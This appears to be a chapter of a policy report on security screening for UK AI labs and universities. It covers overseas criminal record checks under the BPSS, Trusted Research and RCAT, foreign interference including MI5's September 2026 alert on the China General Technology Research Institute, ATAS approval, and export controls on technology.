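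The BPSS has its own rule for candidates who lived abroad for six months or more of the past three years. The organisation must request at least one of the following, or something similar:

- proof of residence abroad
- a reference from a foreign employer or university
- a reference from a British body based abroad, such as an embassy or the British Council
- a police certificate, where the country provides one.

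Read literally, this means a letter from a landlord could be enough, although it would not show whether the tenant had a criminal record. Other parts of the BPSS are stricter, but they are not entirely consistent. Under paragraph 62, if a UK check provides insufficient evidence because the agencies cannot see foreign records, the organisation "shall obtain an overseas police record check". Paragraph 60 covers people who cannot get a UK certificate because they have not lived in the country long enough. For them, the organisation must find other assurance "in line with their risk appetite".

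Someone who arrived in the UK last week and cannot get a UK certificate may therefore be able to pass with references, yet someone who has been here for five months and has a clean UK certificate may also need a foreign police check. The BPSS does not define "insufficient", but paragraph 60 refers readers to the section that contains paragraph 62, which suggests that a police check is the normal route and other evidence is a fallback. The safest approach is to request a certificate from every country where the candidate spent six months or more, and to accept other evidence only if the country will not issue one. The organisation should record its reasons.

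The cost is usually small, but the wait and effort vary. The table covers four countries where many AI researchers have studied or worked. The details for China, India and France come from the government's country lists, *Countries A to F* and *Countries G to P*. The American waiting times come from the FBI, and Illinois Legal Aid confirms the fee.

| Country | Fee | Usual wait | How the candidate applies |
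|---|---|---|---|
| China | Free in most cases | About 7 working days | In person in China, at a notary office where they lived |
| India | £15 through the High Commission in London; varies by state in India | In India, 7 to 10 days in person or up to 30 by post | To the High Commission, or to the police or a passport office in India |
| United States | $18, plus any fingerprinting charge | 48 hours after electronic fingerprinting; about 15 days with a posted fingerprint card; up to 100 days if the whole request is by post | Online or by post, with fingerprints |
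| France | Free | A few days online; about 2 weeks by post | Online, by post or in person |

The British government last updated its entry for China in 2016 and its entry for France in 2020, so employers should confirm the details before relying on them. China is the most difficult of the four for someone already in Britain, because its embassies do not accept applications. A representative may be able to help, after consulting the police in the area where the candidate lived. Screening companies also sell Chinese checks, and the University of Huddersfield charges applicants to its education school £90.41 for a check through one of them.

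Several other places restrict police certificates in ways that affect private employers. South Korea issues them only for immigration purposes and rules out using them for a job application in the UK. Japan issues one only if the law of the requesting country requires it. Hong Kong generally limits them to visas, residence abroad and adoption, and Ireland does not issue them for employment. The British government knows of no way to get one from Iran. A lab that hires from these places often has to rely on references, and the government expects employers to get as much information as they can from references before making an offer.

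NPSA says employers should make every effort to get references from abroad. In many European countries, employers give departing staff an official written reference, and some workers have a government-issued labour book that records every job they have held. A new employer should ask to see these documents, because the previous employer may not write a separate reference.

Even an official certificate may be hard to confirm independently. Germany's Federal Office of Justice will tell an employer whether a German certificate is genuine, but not every country offers this. Countries also define crimes differently, and some erase convictions after a set period. A certificate is weak evidence if the security concern is the foreign government that issued it, because that government controls what the record contains.

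NPSA says an employer with an urgent need can give a recruit temporary, managed access to its site while foreign checks are under way, once it has confirmed the recruit's identity and right to work.

### A 36-month example

Suppose a researcher applies for a job in London. In the past 36 months, the researcher spent 12 months finishing a doctorate in France, then 17 months at a company in Singapore and 5 months at another company in London. The application does not account for the 2 months between the doctorate and the job in Singapore.

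| Period | Months | Evidence of work or study | Evidence about convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in France | 12 | Confirmation from the university | French certificate |
| Unaccounted for | 2 | None | Depends on where the researcher was |
| Company in Singapore | 17 | Employer's reference, or payslips and bank statements | Singapore certificate, if the police will issue one |
| Company in London | 5 | PAYE records or a reference | Basic DBS check |

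British records, including the DBS certificate and the PAYE records, cover only the last row, which is 5 of the 36 months (about 14%). The researcher spent at least 29 months abroad, so the BPSS rule on foreign residence applies.

The time in France is fairly easy to confirm. HEDD covers only UK institutions, so the employer contacts the French university directly, and can ask UK ENIC how the doctorate compares with a British one. The criminal record certificate is free and should arrive within about two weeks.

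A police certificate is harder to get from Singapore. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Full Digitalisation Process For Certificate Of Clearance (COC) Application* (2024), a certificate costs S$55, takes 7 to 14 days and carries a QR code that the recipient can use to confirm it is genuine. The researcher easily meets the requirement of six months' continuous residence, and can apply from London with an old Singapore identification number and scanned fingerprints. However, the police issue certificates only for overseas purposes "as required by the relevant foreign authority". The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Certificate of Clearance* says applicants must show proof of this requirement from a government authority.

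A British government department could cite paragraph 62 of the BPSS in a letter. A private lab may have no equivalent document, because no British authority requires it to make the check. It would then rely on a reference from the Singapore company and proof of residence, which might not reveal a conviction. This is a significant weakness, because the 17 months in Singapore are the longest period in the researcher's recent history.

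The two-month gap passes the BPSS without further evidence, because it is under six months and is the only gap. It does not pass BS 7858, because it is longer than 31 days. If the researcher was travelling, passport stamps and a personal reference from a professional might account for the gap. Otherwise, the researcher could swear a statutory declaration, if top management agrees. The employer would have to resolve the gap before the researcher could start, even conditionally, because it falls within the most recent three years. The employer would also need to confirm two more years of history to complete the five-year screening under BS 7858.

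If the employer requests all the certificates at once, they could arrive within about two weeks and would cost £20 and S$55 in total. The university and the Singapore company may take longer to reply, so the employer should contact them first. It should also ask the Singapore company about the researcher's conduct and reason for leaving, because a reference that gives only dates would add little to what payslips show.

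## Using the Trusted Research guidance against foreign interference

A researcher can pass every check on identity, past jobs and convictions while working on a project funded by a foreign intelligence service. The main British advice on that risk is Trusted Research, which dates from 2019. It is meant to help universities and companies decide whom to work with, what to share and when to ask for help.

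NPSA's *Trusted Research* web page has guides for academics, university leaders and companies, as well as checklists and advice on travel and conferences. NPSA does not tell anyone to avoid foreign partners. In 2021, 60.4% of British research outputs had a co-author abroad, so a ban would disrupt most research. However, NPSA warns companies that a state-backed actor may obtain their research by legitimate means as well as by theft. Joint projects, sponsored posts and investments can all transfer knowledge.

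### The steps for a new collaboration

Suppose a group at a British university studies ways to find data hidden in images. A university abroad offers to pay for a joint project and to send a researcher for six months. Following the guidance, the group would take roughly these steps:

1. Identify the sensitive work. Anyone can already read the group's published papers, but its unpublished code might help a spy hide messages better.
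2. Investigate the partner and the funder. The group finds out who controls the foreign university, whether it has military or intelligence links, and where the money originally comes from.
3. Declare conflicts of interest. Everyone on the project lists outside posts, grants and other commitments that could pull them in another direction.
4. Limit the visitor's access. The visitor can use the project's files and workspace but not the rest of the group's server.
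5. Escalate any doubts. The group takes them to the university's research office, which can ask the government for advice.

The second step is usually the hardest, because a funder can pass money through other organisations. The University of Manchester's *Researchers* (2025), a notice to its staff, promotes an NPSA video about talent plans and money from unvetted outside organisations. Talent plans are government schemes that recruit or reward researchers, often while the researchers keep a post abroad. The video also covers funding conflicts and projects whose scope changes. The second step needs repeating during a project, because work that began as harmless can move towards something sensitive after the contract is signed.

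Universities also have to decide when a conversation between scientists becomes a collaboration. The model answer in NPSA's *Implementation*, a set of discussion exercises for universities, includes a policy that defines formal and informal collaborations and specifies when academics must notify the university. Without such a policy, two friends could write several papers together before the research office heard about it.

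Most of these steps assess a project, a partner or a source of money. The declaration of interests is the main one that assesses an individual, and it depends on that person being honest and well informed. None of the steps involves requesting a criminal record certificate or calling a former employer. A university or lab therefore needs both Trusted Research and ordinary pre-employment screening, because neither can replace the other.

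### Recruiting staff and hosting visitors

The guidance helps recruiters most with commitments that a new colleague may bring from elsewhere. To avoid conflicts of interest, the University of Leeds' *Guidance on trusted research* tells staff to understand a person's background, prior work and lasting commitments before inviting them from overseas. It also tells hosts to think about what will happen when the work ends, including confidentiality.

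A past employer's reference would rarely reveal that a researcher still holds an unpaid post at a foreign university, owes a funder a share of any patents, or has accepted a scholarship with conditions. The China Scholarship Council, a government funder, normally requires its scholars to return to China for at least two years after their studies. Many honest students accept this ordinary condition, but an employer might want to know about it before putting someone in charge of a long project.

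An employer can learn most of this by asking every candidate for a sensitive post the same few questions:

- Do you hold any other post, paid or unpaid?
- Who funded your recent research, and do you still owe them anything?
- Has anyone outside your employer a right to see your results?
- Have you agreed to return to a previous employer or country?

Even if a candidate lies, a written answer gives the employer something to compare with published papers and web pages, and makes it easier to act if the employer discovers the lie later. Asking every candidate also reduces the risk of singling people out by nationality.

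Visitors can be a greater problem than employees because they often skip the recruitment process. An academic may arrange a visit by email and lend the guest a desk and a login. The University of Leeds requires hosts to work with HR so that a visiting researcher has an appropriate visa and a central record as staff or a student before getting access to facilities or the IT network. This gives the university a list of its visitors and lets it close their accounts when they leave. These checks don't establish whether a visitor is trustworthy, so the host still has to decide what the visitor can see.

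The UK government's February 2026 guidance, *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference*, includes staff appointments and student admission criteria among the decisions that a foreign state may try to influence covertly. An interview panel member with an undeclared tie could favour a particular candidate, and screening the candidate would not expose this. Panel members for sensitive posts should therefore declare their interests too.

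### How universities put it into practice

NPSA presented its *Trusted Research Evaluation Framework* (2024) to 24 leading universities at a roundtable in April 2024, and later published a user guide. Universities can use the framework to judge their own progress. It grades their practice by level of maturity, which in assessments of this kind usually means how consistently an organisation does something. At a low level, a good decision depends on one knowledgeable person being available. An organisation at a high level has a written procedure that staff follow in every department, and someone checks that it works.

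A high level doesn't prove that a university makes good decisions. It could have an excellent procedure for tracing funders but no staff who can read Chinese. Managers who assess their own university also have an incentive to be generous, and they know least about the academics who avoid the procedure.

Universities divide the work differently. The University of Leicester's *Processing Trusted Research Enquiries* (2024) is a standard operating procedure from its research governance office, due for review a year later. The University of Glasgow's *Trusted Research* draws on NPSA's academic guide and the evaluation framework, and leaves final responsibility for due diligence with the researchers involved. Researchers understand the science better than an administrator would, and can often see a military use that a lawyer would miss. But they want the project to go ahead, and few have experience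 tracing company ownership. Glasgow's approach works only if researchers can get help and someone else reviews the difficult cases.

Ben Moore, speaking for universities, described such a process to MPs on the Business and Trade Committee on 9 June (*Oral evidence*, 2026). University staff use specialist software to search for military links, and some search the Chinese internet. If they find a possible problem, they can consult government advisers and the security services. Most universities now have a China or international risk group that passes serious cases to senior management. Managers then weigh the scientific benefit against possible military uses, theft of intellectual property, risks to individuals and the university's values. Moore admitted that their view of the benefit is subjective.

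Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency, a research group, told the same hearing about a gap in this process. Staff can review a collaboration when two institutions sign an agreement involving money, but when an academic in Britain writes a paper with a friend in China, there may be no record of it until publication. Dunning had a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating drone swarms, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. Dunning said such papers were very easy to find.

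Moore agreed that collaboration without university oversight was a massive risk, and said universities had treated it as a priority for three years, with mandatory training and regular reminders at departmental meetings. Christopher Smith of UKRI, the public research funder, said institutions find it hardest to know who is talking to whom when an idea is at an early stage. UKRI asks its own questions when academics apply for a grant, but many papers don't need a grant.

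### The Research Collaboration Advice Team

University research offices can take difficult cases to the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which advises research institutions on security risks in international collaborations. The government set up RCAT in 2021 and opened its advice service in March 2022. Academics normally reach it through their university's nominated contact. RCAT serves the academic research sector, so a private AI lab would usually have to rely on NPSA's guidance for industry and its own lawyers.

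UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026), an update from 20 March, gives the scale of the service:

| | By March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research institutions engaged | Over 155 |
| Staff | 19, including 13 advisers |
| Engagements since March 2022 | Over 3,800 |
| Cases managed | Over 500 |

That is about 12 institutions for each adviser and roughly 125 cases a year. University contacts raised most of the cases that needed detailed advice, so RCAT mainly sees problems that a university has already noticed. Artificial intelligence is one of the six topics RCAT advises on most, alongside advanced materials, communications, synthetic biology, advanced robotics and quantum technology.

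The five most common issues are export control, investment law, governance and policies, "Specific Queries", and "Other". Either of the last two could include recruitment. The update gives no figure for questions about hiring, which suggests that they make up a small share of the work or that RCAT doesn't count them separately.

RCAT surveyed institutions in 2023 and again in the summer of 2025, and found that they had become more confident and had developed more formal policies. Institutions reported these improvements themselves, and a university may feel confident because it hasn't looked hard for problems. The 2025 survey also went to institutions that already worked with RCAT, so a university that ignores the subject would be less likely to appear in the results. A count of undeclared collaborations found by an outside reviewer would be better evidence, but the update does not include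 one.

### Pressure on universities

Foreign interference goes beyond espionage. The February 2026 guidance defines it in higher education as a foreign state's attempts to interfere in a provider's decisions or other activities by deceptive, corrupt, coercive or criminal means. A state that argues openly for its interests is exercising legitimate influence. An ambassador may therefore write to a vice-chancellor to complain about a conference, but an official who threatens a staff member's family over it is engaging in foreign interference.

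The government published the guidance on 9 February. *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*, published the same day, reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, had briefed leaders from more than 70 universities. It was the second such briefing and the largest so far. McCallum described how hostile states use professional networking sites and offers of money to build relationships with academics and students.

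The government also announced £3 million for measures against interference, including the Academic Interference Reporting Route, which lets senior university leaders report concerns directly to the government and the security services. A report may look trivial to the university that sends it, but the security services can compare it with others. A junior researcher who comes under pressure cannot use the route directly and must first persuade a manager to take the concern seriously.

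This could be difficult when the university has something to lose. Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University, was researching the use of forced labour from Xinjiang in global supply chains. Chinese pressure on the university reportedly began around 2022, according to *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. It included blocking the university's website in China, which damaged its recruitment of Chinese students. *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* (2025), another RUSI commentary, reposted by Wired-Gov, describes a visit in April 2024 by three Chinese officials, who threatened university employees and demanded an end to the research. There were also apparent attempts to get into online meetings.

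Sheffield Hallam told Murphy to stop the work. By the time the BBC and the Guardian revealed the case in November 2025, the university had apologised and let Murphy resume. Better staff screening would have made no difference, because the Chinese state put pressure on the university through its employees in China and its income from students. A university can reduce this risk by keeping people responsible for student recruitment out of decisions about research.

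Many British universities face a similar conflict. Dunning told MPs that the latest official data showed more Chinese than British nationals among science and engineering postgraduates at five leading universities, including Oxford and Cambridge. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, suggested that these students' fees give universities an incentive to be accommodating. A university that depends on the fees is easier for the Chinese government to threaten, even though few of the students have any connection with China's security services.

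### The MI5 alert of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, MI5 issued a public "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which also calls itself the China Academy of General Technology. MI5 said the institute had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and existed mainly to fund academic research that would improve the ministry's ability to spy.

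MI5 had identified more than 100 academics with links to Britain who had contributed to projects that received CGTRI money. The subjects included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding data inside something innocent, such as a picture). The total covers all the subjects, so it does not show how many academics worked on AI.

News reports differed slightly on how the academics were involved. The Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported that they had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute. The Guardian's report, reposted by China Money Network as *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), said CGTRI had given money to 100 or more academics in return for access to their research. Contributing to a project is a weaker connection than receiving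 a grant, since a co-author may never see the budget. The Guardian also understood that some academics had received Chinese honours, and that MI5 believed it had clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence.

MI5 accepted that many of the academics and universities had acted in good faith, because CGTRI had obscured its links to the ministry. MI5 strongly advised universities to immediately review any current or planned work with the institute. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote to vice-chancellors asking them to make sure their staff ended all arrangements with the institute.

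China denied the accusation, and *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) takes its title from that response. MI5's conclusion rests on intelligence, so outsiders cannot test how strong the evidence is for each project. But the advice does not depend on every detail being right, because a university that cannot find out who is paying for research on covert communications has a good reason to stop, whoever the funder is.

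Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), an analysis from a higher education website, explains why it matters that MI5 issued a public alert, when the government had previously preferred to speak privately to university leaders. Under the National Security Act 2023, people can commit an offence by helping a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that they are doing so. An academic who worked with CGTRI before the alert could plausibly plead ignorance, but one who did so afterwards would find this much harder.

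MI5 also advises academics who work with Chinese universities to make sure that CGTRI is not the ultimate source of the funding. As Wonkhe points out, the source can be very hard to trace, and Britain has no national database of international research collaborations. The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme would not fill this gap, because its general tier covers attempts to influence British politics, and in February 2026 its stricter tier applied only to Russia and Iran.

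### Could hiring checks have revealed the connection?

The standard pre-employment checks would almost certainly have missed an academic's work on a CGTRI project if the academic had applied for a job elsewhere before MI5 issued the alert. The table shows what each check could have revealed.

| Check | What it could have shown |
|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | A real person with permission to work |
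| Employment history | The university post, but not who paid for each project |
| Basic criminal record | Any unspent convictions, which would have been unrelated |
| Search of publications | The institute's name, if a paper acknowledged it |
| Declaration of interests | Grants, posts and honours that the person knew about and declared |
| Tracing a project's funding | The institute, if its Chinese partner disclosed the source or left a public record |

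Only the last three could have revealed the name "China General Technology Research Institute", and before the alert it would have meant little to most employers because it sounds like an ordinary research body. Government vetting, which a private lab cannot request, might have done better because officers can compare a candidate's contacts with intelligence records.

Employers can now search a candidate's papers and funding acknowledgements for both of the institute's English names and its Chinese name. The search takes minutes and suits any research post with sensitive access. If employers find a match, they should ask the candidate what the project involved, who arranged the money and whether any obligations remain. MI5 accepts that many people acted in good faith, which is a strong reason not to reject a candidate for a match alone. Finding no match is also only weak evidence that the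 institute did not fund the candidate's work, because a paper may acknowledge only the Chinese university that passed the money on.

The search also covers only one organisation, and the ministry can continue the same work through another institute with an equally inconspicuous name. For lasting protection, an employer has to ask how every recent project was funded, and ask again after the person starts work.

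For an AI lab, the more direct lesson is about the outside work of its current staff. CGTRI paid for research by people who already had jobs, so it did not need to get anyone hired. Those researchers then shared the results as scientists normally do. A lab's researchers may also advise start-ups, supervise students, accept prizes and write papers with former colleagues. The lab can require approval for outside work in sensitive subjects and ask staff to declare outside income and honours each year. These measures would apply equally to British and Chinese researchers, any of whom could receive an offer from a disguised funder.

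### Too slow, or too suspicious?

Some critics think the system is too slow and short of money. The committee that had heard from Moore and Dunning, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *China and the UK economy* (2026) on 2 November 2026. The report calls for the government to put more resources into research security. Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026) quotes the report's finding about the system in its headline, and reports that delays force cautious universities to give up potentially valuable collaborations.

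Moore had given the MPs the example of research, sponsored by large British companies, that depended on two Chinese PhD students whose expertise nobody else was thought to have. Officials took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the sponsorship was withdrawn. Moore said officials had too few scientific experts to judge complex cases. Universities could accept a refusal based on evidence, but they wanted it quickly. Moore also called RCAT "a bit stretched" by the number of requests. Moore wanted more funding, and one bad case doesn't establish a typical waiting time, although Moore did say that decisions were, on average, slower than universities would like.

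Universities also want money for their own checks. Moore pointed to Canada, which gives universities funds that they must spend on research security. Some Canadian universities that had one person working on the subject now have teams of Mandarin speakers who can trace a partner's subsidiaries and owners. Moore estimated that a British equivalent would cost about £100 million over three or four years. In February the government announced £3 million, for a narrower purpose. After the MI5 alert, MPs and research managers repeated the call for tougher measures and more resources in Times Higher Education's *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (2026).

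In reply, Smith told the committee that universities have an absolute obligation to manage these risks and should find the money by changing their priorities, and that extra regulation could make decisions even slower. Dunning added that spending and staff numbers at the responsible government bodies, including RCAT, were growing, and that British universities no longer joined huge programmes with the Chinese military as a partner. RCAT reports plans to develop its service. These replies show that the system has improved since 2019, but they don't cover how a university should handle a case that takes six months.

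Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (September 2026) argues for a more systemic approach. The openness that makes British universities successful also exposes their knowledge to theft, unauthorised transfer and misuse. More advisers would help with the cases that reach them, but a systemic approach would also have to deal with informal collaborations and hidden funders.

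Other critics worry that security measures discourage good research. In *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration*, Jones (2026) reported on 25 September that a University of Manchester study had found academics critical of the tighter rules. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes the UKRI-funded project that produced the study. Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li planned to use publication records to identify British academics who collaborate internationally, survey a large number of them and interview some in depth.

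A survey is a good way to learn whether academics feel discouraged, but it is less suited to counting the collaborations that never happened or judging whether they would have been safe. Academics who already work with foreign partners also bear most of the burden of the rules, so they may be more critical than their colleagues. But security officers depend on these people to report concerns. If academics think any mention of China will bring months of delay, some will keep quiet and continue informally, where nobody can check the work.

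NPSA's own figures show little sign that the guidance discouraged collaboration with China early on. Collaborations between Britain and China grew by 34.7% from 2018 to 2021, compared with 8.2% for the United States and 8.9% for Germany. However, papers can take years to appear, and the period ended before RCAT opened its service, so the figures cannot show what has happened under the tighter rules since then.

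The criticism is partly about how the system treats Chinese scholars. Sarah Edwards, another committee member, warned against assuming that all Chinese students have a direct link to the state or to espionage. Dunning proposed that universities record membership of the Chinese Communist Party in their registers of interests, and estimated that universities employ at least 1,000 members. Dunning argued that membership involves an oath, secrecy and a duty to inform on others, but said the aim was not to remove these people. Members might still reasonably fear that declaring their membership would damage their careers. Many people join for reasons unrelated to spying, so most entries would be harmless. An employer would need advice on discrimination law before asking candidates about party membership.

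Defenders of the system reply that clear rules make collaboration easier. In *Why research security matters more than ever*, written for the University of Manchester, Thakkar (2026) says the university's new Research Security Hub is about trust and academic freedom, not "red tape or suspicion". In *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China*, the UK government also names fields in which it sees benefits from working more closely with China: climate and environmental science, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food. Smith told MPs that investing in those fields and keeping the policy consistent would be most useful now. The list does not include AI, so it offers AI researchers little reassurance.

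The two complaints overlap. A six-month wait for an answer discourages collaboration even if the answer is yes, and an adviser who understands the science can clear a harmless project quickly. More staff with scientific expertise would therefore help both sides. Tougher rules without more staff would probably make both problems worse.

Better examples might also help. Moore said that eminent academics who have brought in millions of pounds ask for real cases of collaboration going wrong, but that universities mostly had anonymised or hypothetical American ones. NPSA says its short videos are based on real events in British academia, but without names they may not persuade a sceptical professor. The CGTRI alert, issued nearly four months after the hearing, gave the name of an organisation and specific subjects.

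The government had not yet published its new strategy when Jones reported the Manchester findings in late September. It will have to decide whether to set firm limits by subject. Moore said the government mostly judges activities case by case, with no red lines around whole technologies such as AI. The committee wants a small "red zone" of national capabilities that would be off limits to Chinese trade and investment. A similar rule for research would give universities faster answers, but AI is too broad for a single rule to work well, because the rule would cover both a study of crop disease and a tool for hiding messages in photographs.

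## Government approval for foreign researchers and for technology transfer

A private lab cannot request security clearances for its staff, but the British government still checks some foreign researchers before they start work. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), some foreign nationals need approval before they study or research sensitive technical subjects in the UK. Separate laws restrict the transfer of certain knowledge, whoever holds it, and punish people who pass secrets to foreign states.

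### Who needs ATAS approval

*Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* sets out the scheme and its purpose, which is to prevent the transfer of knowledge that could support weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology. Whether someone needs a certificate depends on their nationality, subject, post and visa.

Nationals of 38 countries are exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs. The exempt countries include the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and every member of the European Union. Chinese, Indian, Iranian and Russian nationals are not exempt. According to the FCDO's guidance for applicants, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2025), dual nationals are also exempt if they have a valid passport from an exempt country and a UK visa linked to it.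 A researcher who grew up in China but has a valid Canadian passport and a UK visa linked to it therefore needs no certificate.

The research subjects that require a certificate include artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics, along with most of the natural sciences and engineering. The list for taught master's degrees has only seven subjects, such as physics and aerospace engineering, and does not include AI. An Indian student can therefore take a taught master's in AI without a certificate but needs one for a doctorate.

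Applicants for Student visas, Skilled Worker visas and several other sponsored work visas must include the ATAS certificate with their application. Academic visitors need one before they begin research, but not to get the visa. Holders of a Global Talent visa, which is for leaders and potential leaders in their field, need a certificate to study but not to work as researchers. Some of the most accomplished scientists from non-exempt countries can therefore do sensitive research without ATAS approval.

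Official and university guidance differ on whether ATAS applies to employees on the High Potential Individual visa, which is for recent graduates of leading foreign universities. The FCDO says ATAS applies to these visa holders only when they study, but Imperial College London's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* also lists them under the requirement for employees.

### The application and the wait

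The application is free, and the researcher makes it online. It asks for much more about their academic life than the Baseline Personnel Security Standard does:

- a research statement agreed with the institution, and the name of the project lead
- previous studies and jobs, with an explanation of any gaps
- details of all published papers
- the source of funding
- two referees, ideally people who have known the applicant for more than three years, one from the applicant's home country and one academic.

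The Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a government unit, issues the certificate. It covers a particular project at a particular institution, so a researcher needs a new one if the employer, job title, funding or content of the research changes. The researcher has six months to use it in a visa application. Researchers can apply for the certificate before they have a final employment contract, so a university can start the process early.

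The FCDO aims to decide applications within 30 working days. Seema Malhotra, an FCDO minister, said in a January 2026 debate (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026) that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, and that the FCDO processed about 98% within the target.

According to a written answer, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the FCDO received 33,945 applications from 1 January to 13 November 2025, and 670 of them took longer than 30 working days. That is about 2%, which is probably a slight underestimate because applications from the last few weeks had not yet had time to become late.

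Even a small share of late decisions can disrupt research. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, described delays of up to six months. The university makes no formal offer to a student until ATAS is complete, and the student cannot apply for a visa without that offer. Chamberlain also said other leading universities had reported that companies withdrew from joint projects because they could not wait any longer. Malhotra replied that complex cases can need checks that the FCDO and the Home Office do not control, and that work was under way to sort applications faster and provide extra support for difficult cases.

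In October 2023 the government said it published data for the ATAS scheme as a whole but not decisions by country, according to Parallel Parliament. Foreign Office figures that the Guardian obtained in 2023 show that refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The increase may be partly due to the scheme's extension from students to employed researchers in May 2021.

### Does ATAS apply to a private AI lab?

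ATAS does not apply to most private AI labs. The Home Office's *Skilled Worker* (2026), guidance for the officials who decide visa applications, requires a certificate only if all of these conditions are met:

- The employer is also a licensed Student sponsor.
- The applicant is not a national of an exempt country.
- The job falls under one of the listed occupation codes.
- The job includes PhD-level research in a listed subject.

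A Student sponsor licence allows an institution to bring in foreign students, and the Home Office notes that most employers that hold one are universities. A company that only employs people has no reason to hold one. The FCDO's guidance and the immigration rules also make ATAS conditional on this licence, so a lab without it cannot rely on ATAS, even when sponsoring a researcher from a non-exempt country to work on its most capable model.

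Another gap is that the 21 occupation codes include natural scientists, engineers, research managers and "other researchers", but not programmers or any other IT profession. Even a university may therefore be able to sponsor a software engineer without a certificate, if programming accurately describes the job.

The following examples assume that the person has only the nationality shown.

| Researcher | Post and visa | Certificate needed? |
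|---|---|---|
| Indian | Doctorate in AI at a university, Student visa | Yes |
| Indian | Taught master's in AI, Student visa | No, because the course is not on the taught list |
| Chinese | University AI researcher in a listed occupation, Skilled Worker visa | Yes, if the work is at PhD level |
| Chinese | The same work at a lab with no Student licence, Skilled Worker visa | No |
| Chinese | University AI researcher, Global Talent visa | No |
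| American | Any of these posts | No |

If the government refused a researcher an ATAS certificate for an AI project at a university, the ATAS rules would not stop them from doing similar work at a private lab. The Home Office might refuse them a visa for another reason, but the lab would have no right to know about the ATAS refusal.

### What a certificate tells an employer

A lab may still come across ATAS certificates, because many of its candidates will have studied or worked at British universities. A certificate shows that the government considered the researcher's background and proposed project and was willing to let the project go ahead. A private employer could not establish this much alone, because officials can consult information that employers never see.

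An ATAS certificate is not a security clearance, although Malhotra called ATAS "a national security vetting process". The FCDO (2020) says in its privacy notice that it processes applicants' data for counter-proliferation, meaning to prevent the spread of dangerous weapons technology. Someone who poses no such risk could still copy a company's model weights for a competitor. The certificate also doesn't confirm that the holder has no criminal record, and it doesn't cover offers they have received since it was issued.

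A lab should therefore treat an old certificate as weak favourable evidence about an earlier project. It should conclude nothing if a candidate has no certificate, because the candidate may have held a passport from an exempt country or a Global Talent visa.

ATAS was also not designed to detect hidden funders such as the Chinese institute in MI5's alert of September 2026. Applicants must name their funder but may not know where the money originally came from. British academics never apply. After the alert, Alicia Kearns, a Conservative MP, asked whether the government would reform the scheme. The government replied on 26 October that there were "no current plans" to do so and that universities remain responsible for checking their collaborations (UK Parliament, *China General Technology Research Institute*, 2026).

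### Passing on technical knowledge

Export controls apply to software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Someone in Britain who emails source code to Singapore is exporting it, as is someone who takes it abroad on a laptop. Both need a licence if the code is on the UK's control lists, which cover military items and "dual-use" items with both civil and military uses.

Explaining code to a foreign colleague in a London office is usually not an export under British law. The main exception concerns weapons of mass destruction. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the controls extend to transfers of software or technology within the UK for purposes related to such weapons. A lab could therefore need a licence to explain what it knows to a colleague if it had reason to suspect that they wanted the knowledge for a chemical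 weapons programme. The control depends on the purpose of the transfer, so it applies even if the colleague is British.

By contrast, the American "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, normally the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American permanent residents are exempt. A company in California may therefore need a licence before it shows a controlled design to an engineer on a work visa, even if the design never leaves the building.

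Under the American rule, an employer must consider nationality when deciding what each person can see. Britain does something similar through ATAS, but mostly at universities and before the work begins. A private lab in London can therefore employ a foreign researcher who has gone through neither check.

American law can apply to the London office of an American lab. If the parent company sends the office controlled American technology, letting an employee from a third country see it may count as a "deemed re-export" and need an American licence. The lab would have to check whether it needs a licence before giving everyone in the office access to its internal files.

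### Which AI technology is controlled

Britain's control lists describe items by their technical features and have not had a general entry for AI models or their weights. A model or tool could still fall under another entry, for instance if a company designed it for a weapon or for delivering software that breaks into computers. The lists also cover some quantum computers and some technology for making advanced chips. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt, so publishing an ordinary AI paper rarely needs a licence. The government amends the lists regularly, so a lab should check the current version before it sends technology abroad.

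The United States went further in January 2025, when its Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Separate American controls covered advanced AI chips and the technology for designing and making them.

An AI system that isn't on Britain's export control lists can need a licence because of who will use it. The military end-use control covers unlisted items for armed forces, police or security services in countries under an arms embargo, and for organisations that act on their behalf. The government strengthened the control, which applies to China, in May 2022. Officials cited it in 194 refusals of individual licences in 2025, down from 296 in 2024. These figures cover every kind of product, so they don't show how often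 AI was involved.

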